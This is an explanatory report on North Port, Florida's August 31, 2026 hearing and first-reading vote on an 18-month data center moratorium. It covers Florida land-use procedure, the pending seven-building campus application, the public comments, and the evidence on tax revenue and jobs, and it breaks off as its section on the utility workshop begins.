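# The North Port, Florida, hearing on halting data centers (August 31, 2026)

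## What North Port voted on, and how a Florida city pauses development

On the evening of Monday, August 31, 2026, the City Commission of North Port, Florida, opened a public hearing on a proposed 18-month moratorium on data center development. During a moratorium, a city temporarily stops accepting, processing or approving one type of development. The commission received more than 400 comments and voted nearly seven hours after the first public comment, according to *Seven hours, 400 comments, packed City Hall* by Suncoast Searchlight, a local nonprofit newsroom. The commissioners voted 4-1 to move the moratorium forward.

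A Florida city must vote on an ordinance, which is a local law, at two separate meetings. This was the first vote, so the commission had not yet enacted the moratorium. In *North Port Advances 18-Month Data Center Moratorium*, published in Sarasota Magazine, Doleatto (2026) explained that the decision did not prohibit data centers, reject the application already before the city or start the pause. A week later, in *In North Port, hundreds protest data centers*, Bookstein (2026) reported on the local radio station WSLR that the commission had "passed" an 18-month moratorium, which is true only of the first vote.

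The date can also be confusing because the vote took place after midnight, on September 1, and most reports of the hearing came out in September. The city lists the session as its special meeting of August 31, and local reporters also give that date for the vote.

### The city and its officials

North Port is a fast-growing bedroom community in Sarasota County, on Florida's southwest coast. Its population recently passed 100,000. It is the largest city in the county and has nearly twice as many people as the city of Sarasota. Bookstein describes it as one of the most reliably Republican cities in one of Florida's most Republican counties, and adds that its commission meetings do not usually draw a crowd. Most of the people who came on August 31 asked a conservative local government to limit what a private owner could build on its own land.

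The commission has five members: Mayor Pete Emrich, Vice Mayor Barbara Langdon, and Commissioners David Duval, Demetrius Petrow and Phil Stokes. They adopt the city's laws and set its policy. City Manager Jerome Fletcher runs the staff who carry out that policy, including the planners who review building proposals. City Attorney Michael Fuino advises the commission on what it can lawfully do, and his advice had a strong influence in this case.

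Petrow cast the only no vote in the 4-1 decision because he wanted the moratorium to stop the pending application entirely, and the version before him let city staff go on reviewing it. No commissioner voted against the pause for being too strict. Langdon came closest to that position in July, when she said she preferred a six-month moratorium, as WGCU's *North Port City Commissioners to continue talks regarding data center moratorium* (2026) reported, but in August she voted for 18 months.

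### Why data centers reach cities like this one

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers and the power and cooling equipment they need. Charlotte, North Carolina, which adopted its own pause in June, notes in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that a data center can be anything from an IT closet in an office building to a stand-alone "hyperscale" facility, the industry's word for the largest kind. Servers run day and night, and nearly all the electricity they use becomes heat, so arguments about data centers quickly turn to power lines, cooling water and fan noise.

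Artificial intelligence has made data center projects larger, because training a large AI model and answering users' requests take great numbers of processors working at once. Developers look for large tracts of land with access to electricity and zoning that allows industrial use. Small cities and rural counties often have all of this at lower prices than big cities. In DeSoto County, a rural neighbor of Sarasota County, a company called DCIP Group hopes to build more than a dozen data centers across 1,300 acres, according to Suncoast Searchlight's *DeSoto County approves data center moratorium*. The company planned to put the first on the site of a decommissioned power plant.

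North Port's case is smaller. North Port Holdings 300 LLC applied to build a seven-building campus in the city's sparsely populated northeastern corner, north of Interstate 75.

Several nearby governments had already acted by then. Business Observer's *Sarasota County bans data center applications for one year* reported that the county's commissioners voted 5-0 in July to stop accepting or reviewing data center applications for a year. North Port still had to decide for itself, because a county's land-use rules generally apply outside city limits and a city makes its own. FSU College of Law's *Florida in the National Landscape* contrasts New York, where the governor ordered a temporary statewide moratorium in July 2026, with Florida, which passed a law regulating large data centers but kept local authority over land development in place. The decision to pause in Florida therefore falls to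 individual city and county commissions, and in North Port it fell to five commissioners.

### How a Florida city controls what people build

The broadest tool is the comprehensive plan, a long-range document in which a city decides what each part of its territory is for. Florida law requires every city and county to have one and to make later development decisions consistent with it. North Port's plan puts the proposed site in Activity Center 6, or AC-6. The city gave the area that designation in 2002, according to its *Data Center Application Info*, and the plan describes it as an "employment epicenter." Zoning there allows light and heavy industry, warehouses, offices, shops and apartment buildings, among other uses.

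Zoning and the development code turn the plan into rules. Zoning determines how an owner may use a parcel. The code sets the standards a project must meet, such as how far a building must be from its neighbors. North Port's Unified Land Development Code has no provisions specifically for data centers. At the commission's July 21 meeting, Petrow pointed out that the city had no definition of a large-scale data center. "How do we even regulate this topic?" he asked, according to WGCU.

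A developer whose land already has suitable zoning does not need to ask for a change in the law. It files a site and development plan showing where the buildings, roads, ponds and utilities would go, and city staff check the plan against the code. North Port staff first do a sufficiency review, checking only whether the application is complete enough to examine. The applicant can supply anything missing. A complete application moves on to full technical review, where staff examine its substance. Passing the first stage is not approval, as Doleatto (2026) noted in *New North Port Data Center Filings Detail Water Use, Wetland Impacts* while the city was still deciding whether the company's revised filing was complete.

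Depending on the type of application, a project either goes to the commission for a public vote or can receive administrative approval, meaning that staff approve it under existing rules without a commission vote. The advantage of administrative approval is that when a project meets every written standard, a vote would delay it and could let commissioners refuse it for reasons that aren't in the code. But if the standards don't mention generator noise or cooling water, staff have little basis for limiting either at a data center, however many residents object. The commission was due to reconsider its administrative approval process on August 31 but postponed the item to a later meeting.

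The practical case for a moratorium is that a city in North Port's position needs months to draft new standards and, without a pause, has to judge applications by the old ones until the new ones are ready.

### A pause, a ban and a denial

A denial applies to one application, and the city identifies the requirement that the proposal fails to meet. Other owners can still apply to build the same thing, and the same applicant can usually try again. Fuino warned commissioners that stopping the pending application outright could bring a legal challenge, because applicants ordinarily get a chance to correct the deficiencies that staff find.

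A ban prohibits a type of land use and has no end date. To impose one, a city changes its permanent rules so that nobody may build a data center in some zones, or anywhere. Many speakers in North Port wanted a ban. "We need a permanent ban," one resident told the commission in July.

A moratorium also concerns a type of use, but it expires. The city then resumes judging applications under the rules in force at that time, which are the original ones unless it has changed them. Florida courts accept such pauses within limits. In *WCI Communities v. City of Coral Springs* (2004), a state appeals court addressed the standard, under which a local government may adopt a moratorium if its purpose is to preserve the status quo and it is rationally connected to an effort to change the government's development regulations. A city that declares a pause and then drafts nothing is therefore in a weaker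 legal position than one that can show it is working on new rules.

Governments use these pauses in different ways. Ormond Beach, on Florida's Atlantic coast, adopted an 18-month moratorium this summer, the same length as North Port's, and its staff are using it to prepare the plan and code amendments for a total ban (Ormond Beach Observer, *Ormond Beach to proceed with data center ban during 18-month moratorium*). Hernando County, north of Tampa, approved 365 days to evaluate whether large data centers fit with surrounding land uses and how they would affect public facilities (Safuto, 2026, *Hernando commission approves 365-day data center moratorium*). The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, recommends pauses of at least 180 days so that residents have time to take part. Its guide, *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*,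 cites Groton, Connecticut, which paused data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and later banned those above 12,500.

Groton's permanent rule was narrower than its pause, since buildings between the two sizes became possible again. So a moratorium is poor evidence of what a city will finally decide. North Port's commissioners had not settled on a final policy. Langdon said in July that she wanted protections without shutting out projects that might benefit residents, while others were more concerned with stopping this campus before any rules existed for it.

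### Why there are two votes

Florida law requires a city to read a proposed ordinance on at least two separate days before adopting it, though in practice the clerk usually reads only the title aloud. The commission decides at first reading whether the proposal should go forward, and at second reading whether it becomes law. Between the two, residents can study the text, the city attorney can fix problems, and commissioners can change their minds. North Port handles routine business the same way. In an earlier year, the commission voted unanimously to send a debt management policy to a second reading, and the policy still had to come back for final adoption, according to City of North Port's *Debt management policy continued to second reading*.

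Lakeland, a city between Tampa and Orlando, went through the same process for its own data center moratorium a few weeks before North Port. Tampa Bay 28, a television station, reported that readings were scheduled for July 6 and July 20, with public comment at both, but the final vote came on August 3. Commissioners approved the one-year pause 4-3, and it took effect immediately, according to LkldNow's *Lakeland approves one year moratorium on data centers* (2026).

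North Port's rules were also unchanged on the morning of September 1, although its vote margin was wider than Lakeland's.

### Timeline

- July 20, 2026: In the evening, the city receives a site and development plan application for a data center and office project from North Port Holdings 300 LLC.
- July 21: At a regular meeting the next day, the commissioners vote unanimously to schedule a discussion and vote on an 18-month moratorium. By 3-2 they also adopt Langdon's proposal for a public workshop, as Lechtenstein (2026), in *North Port headed towards data center moratorium*, reported for WSLR.
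- August 11: The city announces the workshop in City of North Port's *North Port to host a Commission Workshop on data centers* (2026) and promises presentations by subject experts.
- August 31: The applicant files a revised application, minutes into the special meeting by Suncoast Searchlight's account. The hearing runs past midnight and ends with the 4-1 vote on first reading.
- September 3: The workshop lasts roughly four hours. The regional electric utility, the regional water authority and an industry group give presentations. The commissioners take no vote.
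- September 8: This is the date to which the commission had postponed three related matters, among them the drafting of land-use rules for data centers. The City of North Port has no entry for that day in its list of meetings on the subject.
- September 22: The second and final vote is due at a regular meeting. The city's list includes this meeting, with the data center discussion starting just under three hours into the recording. The entry confirms that the commission took the subject up again, but it does not give the result of a vote.

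## The application for a seven-building data center campus

North Port Holdings 300 LLC wants to build seven data center buildings with about 896,000 square feet of floor space, including about 123,200 square feet of offices. The site covers roughly 112 acres on three parcels north of Interstate 75 and south of Yorkshire Street, in what locals call the Yorkshire area. Suncoast Searchlight places it near the Charlotte County border.

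The City of North Port's project page puts the land in the northeastern corner of the city, while *In General*, the chapter of the city's development code that defines the zoning districts, puts Activity Center 6 in the southeastern corner. Both descriptions use Yorkshire and the interstate as landmarks, so they almost certainly refer to the same area.

On August 31 the company filed revised plans, which Doleatto reviewed for Sarasota Magazine. The plans reserve about 22.5 acres, a fifth of the site, for stormwater ponds. The company would extend public water lines to the property and treat its wastewater on site. The plans also include a future electrical substation, which the company intends to design and submit for approval separately. The filing gives no firm figure for the campus's electrical load and does not identify a cooling system. Staff can therefore check where the buildings and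 ponds would go, but not how much power the campus would use, which is the main difference between a data center and a warehouse of the same size.

### Deep Park

The data center is part of Deep Park, a larger plan for 282 acres of private land. The company has submitted a master concept plan, which broadly outlines what could be built where over time. About 62 acres nearest the interstate would hold restaurants, hotels, light industry and other commercial uses. Another 107 acres would hold several types of housing. The City of North Port describes the remaining 112 acres as retail and lists banks, offices, storage and the data center there.

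That is hard to reconcile with the revised site plan, which allots about 112 acres to the data center alone. If the site plan is right, the campus fills its whole "pod", the company's term for each of the three areas, and leaves no room for the banks. The data center would then occupy two-fifths of Deep Park.

The housing may be harder to get approved than the data center. City of North Port's *Activity Center Districts*, the chapter of the code that covers areas like AC-6, normally requires apartments to be part of a vertically mixed development, such as homes above shops or offices. A developer who wants to put housing on separate land beside other uses needs a binding concept plan that the City Commission has approved. The housing must also include at least two types of home, with no detached houses, and be within a quarter of a mile of the other uses. Deep Park has a separate housing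 pod, so it would appear to need the commission's approval.

The company has so far submitted a voluntary plan, which needs no public hearing. It can choose whether staff or the commission reviews the plan. So the commissioners will probably get to vote on Deep Park's apartments at some point, but they have no vote on its data center under the code.

### The company behind it

Records list Avshalom Peretz as a representative of North Port Holdings 300 LLC and Avi Peretz as its agent, Doleatto reported after the hearing. The company's mailing address is in Valley Stream, New York. In November 2022 the company paid $1.74 million for dozens of parcels in the county, according to a deed that names SRQ–Tropical Land LLC as the seller. The price it paid for the data center site is unclear, because the application covers only three parcels and Doleatto did not match them to those in the deed. If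 the parcels in the deed made up all of Deep Park, the price would be about $6,200 an acre. A map published with Bookstein's radio report also shows land belonging to North Port Equities, whose relationship to North Port Holdings is unclear.

Neither the city nor the local press has named a tenant or an operator for the campus. A landowner can seek approval for data center buildings before it has a customer for them, but the missing name matters because the eventual operator may have its own requirements for power and cooling. In July, Commissioner Phil Stokes complained about the lack of detail and asked what the applicant really meant to build and which technologies it would use to limit the effects. The revised filing covered only part of this, and the company sent nobody to the August 31 hearing.

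### Why the site suits a data center

The city's zoning already favors the project. In each district, an owner may build a "primary" use without a commission vote (known as "by right"), but a "special exception" needs one, according to City of North Port's *Unified Land Development Code*, the city's guide to the code. Primary uses in AC-6 include offices, warehouses, light industry, heavy industry, incinerators and automobile junkyards. Only one other activity center, AC-10, allows heavy industry by right.

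North Port's table of uses does not list data centers. When a use is missing from the table, the code administrator, a city official, applies the rules for the most similar listed use, using a standard industry classification or a traffic engineers' manual as a guide. For a data center, the obvious candidates are an office, a warehouse or some kind of industry, and AC-6 allows all of them by right. The omission therefore does little to help the project's opponents, who would have to persuade the administrator that a data center most resembles a use AC-6 restricts.

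The size limits are not much of an obstacle either. In AC-6, a developer may build as many square feet of floor as the site has square feet of land. On 112 acres, that would be about 4.9 million square feet, more than five times what the company proposes. Buildings may be up to 100 feet tall. The minimum setback is 10 feet at the side and 20 feet at the rear, unless a required landscape buffer is wider.

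Large data centers already existed when North Port wrote these rules. The city began rewriting its code in 2015, and the commission adopted the new version in August 2024, less than two years before the application arrived. The commissioners could have made data centers a special exception then, which would have guaranteed a public hearing and a vote on this campus.

Instead, city staff make the decision. Under the code that the City of North Port (2024) adopted, the administrator decides site development and infrastructure plans, the type of application the company filed. The code requires no hearing before the planning board or the commission, and no newspaper or mailed notice of one. The applicant does have to hold a neighborhood meeting. It must mail an invitation to every owner within 1,200 feet of the property, post a sign there at least 15 days ahead, and give the city a written account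 of the meeting before staff can approve the project. The mailing may reach few homes in a sparsely populated area, and nobody at the meeting can reject the project.

Anyone with a grievance against the administrator's decision can appeal to a zoning hearing officer and then, within 30 days of that officer's ruling, to the county's circuit court. A pending appeal suspends proceedings on the project, so opponents can use one to delay it. To win, they would still need to show that the administrator had applied the code wrongly.

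Administrative approval also explains much of the appeal of a moratorium. Under the existing code, the plan would never come before the commissioners, so they could not vote it down. To affect the outcome, they had to change the rules or pause the review while they did so.

Approval is not certain. Staff from several departments still have to find that the plan meets the city's requirements for stormwater, utilities, natural resources and many other things, and officials indicated at the August hearing that approval would be difficult to get.

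### The company's case for jobs and taxes

The company argues that a data center is what the city asked for when it set this land aside for employment and intense development. In its application, the company writes that the campus "directly advances this vision" by bringing a "substantial employment focused use" to the area. The company also promises a broader tax base, large private investment and more technology jobs in North Port. It makes a similar argument for Deep Park as a whole, citing goals in the city's comprehensive plan that favor new commercial and manufacturing businesses.

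The company has a strong case on zoning, because the city chose this land for intense commercial and industrial use more than two decades ago. The tax argument is also reasonable for a bedroom community, where homeowners presumably pay much of the property tax and a large private investment could reduce their share.

The jobs argument is weaker. The City of North Port's summary of the company's case includes no number of jobs and no estimate of tax revenue. Most of the campus would house machines, and the offices, where many of the employees would presumably work, make up about 14 percent of the floor space. A data center could bring in a lot of taxable equipment without becoming an "employment epicenter," which suggests a place where many people go to work each day. Nobody can judge how well the campus fits the plan until the company gives a headcount.

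### Why the city withheld the records in July

When the commissioners first discussed a moratorium, on July 21, the public did not know whose project had prompted it. City Manager Jerome Fletcher confirmed that North Port had received one application for a possible data center, as WGCU reported, but nobody named the project or the developer during the discussion. Lechtenstein (2026) reported in *North Port schedules data center moratorium vote* that the city's communications office answered a question about the project with a written statement saying the records were "exempt from public records disclosure at this time."

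The office was relying on an exemption in Florida law that, by its account, makes records confidential when they concern a private business's plan to locate, relocate or expand in the state. The usual argument for such secrecy is that it lets a company compare sites and talk to officials without alerting competitors or driving up the price of land.

That argument is weaker here because the company had already bought land in the county and moved from exploratory talks to a formal application. On the other hand, a new data center fits the exemption as the city described it, and the words "at this time" implied that the secrecy would end, which it soon did. The city has since posted application documents on its project page, and a resident cited the project's approximate size at the August 31 hearing.

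The commissioners voted to schedule the moratorium ordinance while residents could not examine the plans that prompted it. One of the matters the commission postponed from August 31 to September 8 was a process for telling commissioners about nondisclosure agreements, in which officials promise a company to keep its plans confidential. The local coverage does not report such an agreement with North Port Holdings 300.

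### From the first filing to the latest status

The application arrived on the evening of July 20. Staff reviewed it for sufficiency and found that it lacked needed information. The company submitted a revised version electronically, minutes into the August 31 meeting.

The commission had never voted on the application. Suncoast Searchlight reported that the city had "previously rejected" it by then, which can sound like a refusal of the project itself. The City of North Port refers to "insufficiencies" that the applicant has to address, which fits better with what happened next, when the company submitted more documents for the same campus and staff took them in. If the commission had denied the application, the code would normally have barred the company from resubmitting for a year. Bookstein's description of a campus "already working its way through city review" overstates the application's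 progress, since it had not yet passed the first check.

Both filing dates invite suspicion because the first came a day before the commissioners took up a moratorium and the second as they met to vote on one. A developer has good reason to apply before a pause begins, and City Attorney Michael Fuino warned that the city would have difficulty defending a ban on a project already in the process. But a routine deadline could also explain the second date. City of North Port's *Chapter 2* (2023), an early draft of the code's rules on development review, gives staff 30 days to judge whether an application is sufficient and then gives the applicant 30 days to fix any problems before staff deny it. If the adopted code kept those periods, a company that filed on July 20 could easily have faced a deadline around the end of August.

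According to the same draft, state law gives a city 120 days to decide an application that staff handle, starting only when the city finds the application sufficient. Until then, the applicant is using up its own time and cannot formally put the review on hold, because the adopted code allows holds only after that finding. Holds may total no more than 180 days unless staff agree in writing to extend them, so a developer could not count on holds alone to keep an application active through an 18-month moratorium.

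As of September 10, the city had not announced whether the revised application was sufficient. By mid-November, the city had written on its project page that staff had done a sufficiency review and were waiting for the company to address the insufficiencies. It gave no date for that review. The revised version probably fell short too, since the city had updated the page after the September 22 meeting, but the wording could be left over from the first round. Either way, the city's latest published status was that the application was pending and had not reached full technical review.

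## Seven hours of public comment

On the evening of August 31, the line to enter the commission chamber ran around a 50-foot corridor to a metal detector. Dozens of people waited in an overflow room. Others sat in the upstairs lobby or lined the halls until their turn to speak. Suncoast Searchlight reported that the crowd numbered in the hundreds at first and that about a dozen people remained for the vote, after midnight.

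Nobody from North Port Holdings 300 attended. The company had no obvious duty to attend, because the commission was considering a city ordinance, not the company's application. But residents had questions only the company could answer, such as who would run the campus and how many people would work there. The hearing also took place three days before the workshop with the electric utility and the regional water authority.

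As the night went on, speakers strayed from the data center to complain about overdevelopment, corporate greed and the price of gas and groceries. At least one brought up the Battle of Hamburger Hill, a bloody American assault in the Vietnam War.

### Why it took so long

The city's rules account for much of the hearing's length. City of North Port's *City Commission Policy — Public Comment* (2020) allows anyone who attends a meeting to speak for three minutes. Others can leave a voicemail of up to two minutes and 15 seconds, or send an online comment of up to 2,000 characters, which takes about two minutes to read aloud. Staff must play every valid voicemail and read out every valid online comment at the meeting. Suncoast Searchlight calls this procedure unique to North Port.

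The city accepts remote comments from 8 a.m. on the day before a meeting until an hour before it starts. Staff play the voicemails near the beginning, so many of the people who had stood in line probably listened to recordings before they could speak. The policy also sets aside time for comments on any subject, which may explain why grocery prices came up at the hearing.

### What the comment counts can show

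Suncoast Searchlight reported that the commission received more than 400 comments. Bookstein reported that more than 400 people packed the chambers and that over 180 comments and voicemails came in. The first figure of 400 counts comments and the second counts attendees, and many people attend hearings without speaking.

The most likely explanation is that Bookstein's 180 covers only comments sent online or by phone, and that the other 220 or so in Suncoast Searchlight's total came from people in the building. But the seven hours from the first comment to the vote included the commissioners' debate, so 400 comments would have averaged about a minute each at most. Some of the 400 may have been cards. North Port lets people hand in a card for or against an item instead of speaking, and the clerk's staff announces their position in a few seconds.

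The opposition was overwhelming by either count. Suncoast Searchlight found only three comments in favor of the data center. All 13 residents who spoke in person at the July 21 meeting had also opposed data centers, according to Lechtenstein.

The 99 percent opposition among commenters is not a reliable measure of opinion across North Port. The 400 commenters equaled about 0.4 percent of the city's population, and they were people who cared enough to comment. Some may not have lived in the city. City of North Port's *Public Comment* page asks for a name, email address and phone number, but not a home address.

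Bookstein noticed that many of the comments and voicemails also appeared to come from the same script. One caller gave a firm "no" to data centers, citing water, the power grid, noise, air pollution and corporate profit. The script is good evidence that somebody had organized the opposition and that many people agreed with it enough to call, but weaker evidence that each of them had looked into this particular project. The city allows only one comment per person, by any method, which should have prevented repeat counting.

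Polls show more mixed opinion. Zencity's *Powering Growth or Pushing Back?* (2026) reports an April survey of 1,909 Americans, including 437 Floridians. Of the Floridians, 37 percent supported building more data centers, 30 percent opposed it and 33 percent took neither side. In a sample of that size, the seven-point lead could be due to chance. Zencity also warned local officials against relying too heavily on "the people in the room." It has a commercial interest in that advice because it runs resident surveys for local governments and its platform hosts North Port's data center page.

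Zencity asked about data centers in general, and people are much less welcoming when the site is close to home. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026), an economics paper, cites a poll from this year in which roughly 70 percent of Americans opposed having data centers near them. GMU CARE's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2026), a George Mason University policy brief, cites a newspaper poll from the state, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world. The share of Virginians comfortable with a new one in their own community fell from 69 percent in 2023 to 35 percent in 2026. In June, 86 percent of voters in Monterey Park, California, voted to ban data centers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground*.

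Most North Port residents would therefore probably have opposed the campus in a proper poll too, though a margin of more than 100 to one is very unlikely. The city has invited residents to take a survey, but they choose whether to answer, so it would have some of the same bias as the hearing.

### Surveillance, distrust and a duty to creation

Most commenters raised practical objections about water, electricity, noise and wildlife. Others had reasons that no engineering study could settle.

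Dominic Faircloth told the commissioners to call him John Connor, after the *Terminator* character who leads the human resistance to a hostile AI. He described the project as an "industrial military surveillance data center" of 50 megawatts and a million square feet. Commissioner David Duval also cited an estimate of 50 megawatts, and the plans show 896,000 square feet. Neither the city nor the local press has reported any link between the campus and the military or a surveillance company, but residents cannot rule one out because the applicant has not named a tenant.

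Lori Lynch, another resident, objected to Flock cameras, which record license plates and which many police departments use. Petit reported in *Lakeland residents push back on proposed data center before formal city review* that people in Lakeland had also raised surveillance. This is a weak argument against the building because a camera company can store its images in any state, so North Port could refuse the campus without removing any cameras.

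Some speakers distrusted the officials themselves. One told commissioners who might vote for data centers that "we will remember your name forever." Gigi Lookoff, a homeschooling mother of four who dries the family's clothes on a line to save money, said she expected the city to waste any revenue from the project. "When the money's there, you're going to blow it," she said, and told the commissioners to cut spending instead. Her children spoke after her and presented their own research on the harms of data centers.

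In Zencity's national survey, only 22 percent of respondents trusted local officials for accurate information about a data center's effects, while 57 percent trusted independent environmental groups. Zencity also found that residents were more likely to oppose a project when the developer's role seemed unclear or was disclosed late. North Port residents had some reason to be suspicious, whatever they thought of data centers, because the city had withheld the application records in July and the company did not attend the August hearing.

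Garin Tuiyev, who was born in the Soviet Union, was less hostile to companies, calling big business essential but adding that "the people are what makes a community." Tuiyev said ordinary citizens in the Soviet Union, and then in Russia, had no say in what happened around them. This argument about who should decide also applies to North Port, where residents had seven hours to discuss a moratorium but the city's code gives them no such hearing on the site plan itself.

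Overdevelopment is a natural worry in a city that has grown as fast as North Port. One person said a data center would "completely destroy what's left of the city." But a ban on data centers alone would not keep the land green, because the owner could still build warehouses or heavy industry there.

Lynch saw the question as mainly religious. She quoted the first verse of Genesis and said, "We are killing His creation." She also defended federal protection for scrub jays and warned about the loss of bees. A promise of tax revenue or a plan to replace lost wetlands elsewhere may do little to persuade someone who holds this view.

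Several people wanted the city to ban data centers instead of pausing them. Lookoff told the commissioners not to "kick the can down the road." Her complaint was fair, because the city could spend 18 months writing new rules and then approve a data center that met them. But the commissioners were considering only a temporary measure that night. Residents in Citrus County, north of Tampa, pressed their commissioners in much the same way. The Floridian's *Citrus County Issues Moratorium on Data Centers to Consider Pros & Cons* describes talk of a permanent halt there and warnings that commissioners who voted for data centers could lose the next election.

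### Republican voters who wanted regulation

The crowd ranged from young liberals to blue-collar workers in "Gulf of America" T-shirts, which used President Trump's new name for the Gulf of Mexico. Bookstein was struck by how many speakers combined conservative principles with a demand for government action. Lookoff wanted less public spending but also wanted the city to stop the project. Lynch praised the kind of federal environmental rules that conservatives often criticize.

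A voter can hold these positions without much contradiction, distrusting both the government and large companies and wanting local people to control what happens near their homes. The positions are harder to reconcile with property rights, another conservative cause. In the local coverage, very few speakers defended the company's right to build on its own land.

Similar alliances had formed elsewhere in Florida. In June, WUSF (2026), a public radio station in Tampa, reported that a proposed data center in Lakeland had united Republicans, Democrats, environmentalists, engineers, retirees and opponents of growth. More than 50 of them went to a commission meeting although the project was not on the agenda, and 18 spoke against it. In January, WUSF's *DeSantis, Trump weigh impact of AI data centers as outrage builds* (2026) described opposition across party lines, after residents of Palm Beach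 County spent hours arguing against a project there.

Florida's Republican leaders had also moved to regulate data centers. Governor Ron DeSantis signed a law on large data centers in May. James Fishback ran in this summer's Republican primary for governor partly on a promise to ban them. He won about 10 percent of the vote and lost in a landslide to Congressman Byron Donalds.

Bookstein argued that even 10 percent could matter in a close general election if those voters cared about data centers above all else. The primary results can't show that they did, because Fishback's supporters may have liked him for other reasons. Many Donalds voters may also have opposed a data center near their homes. North Port is a better example of how little the issue follows party lines. The hearing in this mostly Republican city was nearly unanimous, only weeks after Republican voters had rejected the candidate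 who promised a ban.

### The case for the data center

Only John Krebsbach spoke in person in favor of the data center. He asked the city to at least consider the benefits, such as property tax revenue. The crowd booed him as he walked back to his seat. He later told Suncoast Searchlight that the money could pay for more infrastructure, and that he worried about people reacting emotionally to something new when they should "do the research."

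His position was mild, and the reaction to it is another reason to be careful with the count, because it may have discouraged others in the room who agreed with him from saying so.

Doleatto described other arguments in the project's favor. One commenter said a large data center adds unusually valuable property to the tax rolls without bringing a comparable number of residents who need city services. Another opposed the moratorium because the city had marked the area for employment in 2002. He thought technology jobs could let some residents stop commuting to other cities, and he said the application didn't establish that the project was "hyperscale" or inherently dangerous.

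He was right that the application gives no firm figure for electricity use. The argument from the 2002 designation is also serious, because the company bought its land in the county two decades later and could reasonably have relied on it. But the designation doesn't mean the city should approve any employer on any terms, since a landowner who relies on the zoning can still have to meet limits on noise or water.

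Some speakers acknowledged that the campus could bring construction jobs, investment and tax revenue, but wanted enforceable limits on noise, resource use and infrastructure costs. Others asked for independent environmental studies, wide setbacks from homes and a guarantee that the developer would pay to dismantle the campus at the end of its life. Suncoast Searchlight's count of three may include only outright supporters, and not people whom the right conditions might have persuaded.

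### How much tax a data center pays

Krebsbach's argument is strongest in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centers. Power 107's *Cautionary advice to governments granting overzealous tax breaks* reports figures from the National Taxpayers Union, a group that favors lower taxes. Data centers provided 38 percent of the county's revenue in 2025, and the tax on their equipment alone was projected to raise more than $1.3 billion in 2026. The county recently cut taxes because it was collecting so much, which partly answers Lookoff's fear that officials would simply spend the money.

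Most places should expect far less. Olney Enterprise's *How Much Revenue Do Data Centers Generate For Local Governments?* gives the example of a $550 million Amazon data center in Warrenton, also in Virginia, which was expected to bring in about $900,000 a year, less than 0.2 percent of the investment. According to the article, the largest sums are possible only where local governments can tax the computing equipment as well as the land and buildings. Where they can tax only real estate, a finished campus may bring in several hundred thousand dollars to a few million a year.

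Closer to North Port, the developer of the data center proposed in DeSoto County has said that the first phase alone could produce revenue equal to half of the county's current budget, according to Business Observer's *Texas developer proposes multibillion-dollar data center to be built in rural DeSoto*. The developer has an interest in a high estimate. DeSoto is also one of the poorest counties in the state, so the same revenue would be a smaller share of a richer county's budget.

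Florida's local governments can tax business equipment, which helps Krebsbach's case. They set their rates in mills, and one mill is $1 for every $1,000 of taxable value. A campus with $1 billion in taxable property would pay the city $1 million a year for each mill it charges. The county and the school district charge their own property taxes. Nobody can do this calculation for North Port yet, because the city's summary of the application doesn't give a value for the buildings or the equipment.

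State politics makes the revenue less certain. The Florida Senate's *SB 552* (2026) would change state law to match a proposed constitutional amendment that would stop cities, counties and school districts from taxing business equipment. If Florida adopted that amendment, North Port would lose what is often the largest part of a data center's tax bill. Tampa Free Press' *Florida TaxWatch Warning* reported that lawmakers also began their 2026 session with plans for deep cuts to property taxes in general. Cuts for homeowners alone, however, could make a large commercial taxpayer more valuable to a city of commuters.

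*Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026), which summarizes recent research, supports a cautious version of the argument. It reports that data centers generate significant property tax revenue, sometimes enough to allow lower tax rates, but that their wider economic benefits are weak or negligible in rural counties. Local governments that gain a lot of revenue may still want control over new projects. Loudoun County, for example, voted in March 2025 to require a special exception for data centers instead of approving them automatically.

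### How many people would work there

The promise of technology jobs is harder to support. According to GMU CARE, a typical 250,000-square-foot data center employs about 50 people once it is running, and roughly half are contract workers. At the same ratio, North Port's campus would employ about 180. The campus's offices could raise that number.

Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* reaches a similar figure with a different method. The economists Dany Bahar and Greg Wright studied about 1,500 data centers and compared places where developers built one with places where they announced one and then canceled it. This is a better test than a comparison with ordinary counties, because places that attract data centers tend to be growing faster already. They found that a first large data center added roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. Wages did not change, and home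 prices rose by 2 to 5 percent. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all donate to Brookings, and they would have preferred a larger jobs figure.

Bahar and Wright also found that data centers added data processing jobs both when large technology companies built them for their own use and when landlords built them to lease out. Only the technology companies' sites also produced growth in telecommunications. If North Port Holdings 300 plans to lease out its buildings, the city can expect the smaller benefit.

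Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, found a clear increase in jobs in urban areas and almost none in rural ones. In a county with 100,000 private-sector jobs, a 4 percent increase would be 4,000 jobs, far more than Bahar and Wright's estimate. The estimates may differ partly because Bahar and Wright's figure seems to be based on jobs in data processing and telecommunications, while a countywide total also includes jobs at other businesses that benefit. Yue told Georgia Tech that "location, not facility size" determines whether those wider benefits appear.

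North Port is hard to classify. It belongs to a metropolitan area, which favors the higher estimate, but it is a bedroom community, and the site is in one of its emptiest parts. If the specialist suppliers are based elsewhere, much of the extra work will go to them.

Construction would temporarily employ many more people. GMU CARE estimates up to 1,500 workers on a single site, with each building taking about 12 to 18 months. *The Economic & Fiscal Impact of a Data Center Development* (2026) estimates that an 880,000-square-foot project in Calvert County, Maryland, almost the same size as North Port's, would support about 6,000 jobs during construction. It estimates that this phase would generate only $2.9 million in taxes for the county, compared with more than $28 million for the state. Builders can move to another site when the work ends, but the residents who hoped for a technology career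 close to home would be competing for perhaps 200 permanent jobs in a city of more than 100,000 people.

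## Water, electricity, noise and wildlife: the residents' claims and the evidence

Most of the evidence on the residents' practical objections comes from the company's revised plans, which few of the August 31 speakers could have seen, and from the September 3 workshop.

### Who spoke at the workshop

The city of North Port advertised the workshop as a chance to "move beyond speculation" and hear from experts. Three organizations gave presentations: Florida Power & Light (FPL), the electric utility; the Peace River Manasota Regional Water Supply Authority, which sells drinking water wholesale in Charlotte, DeSoto, Manatee and Sarasota counties; and the Florida Digital Infrastructure and Security Alliance, an industry group.

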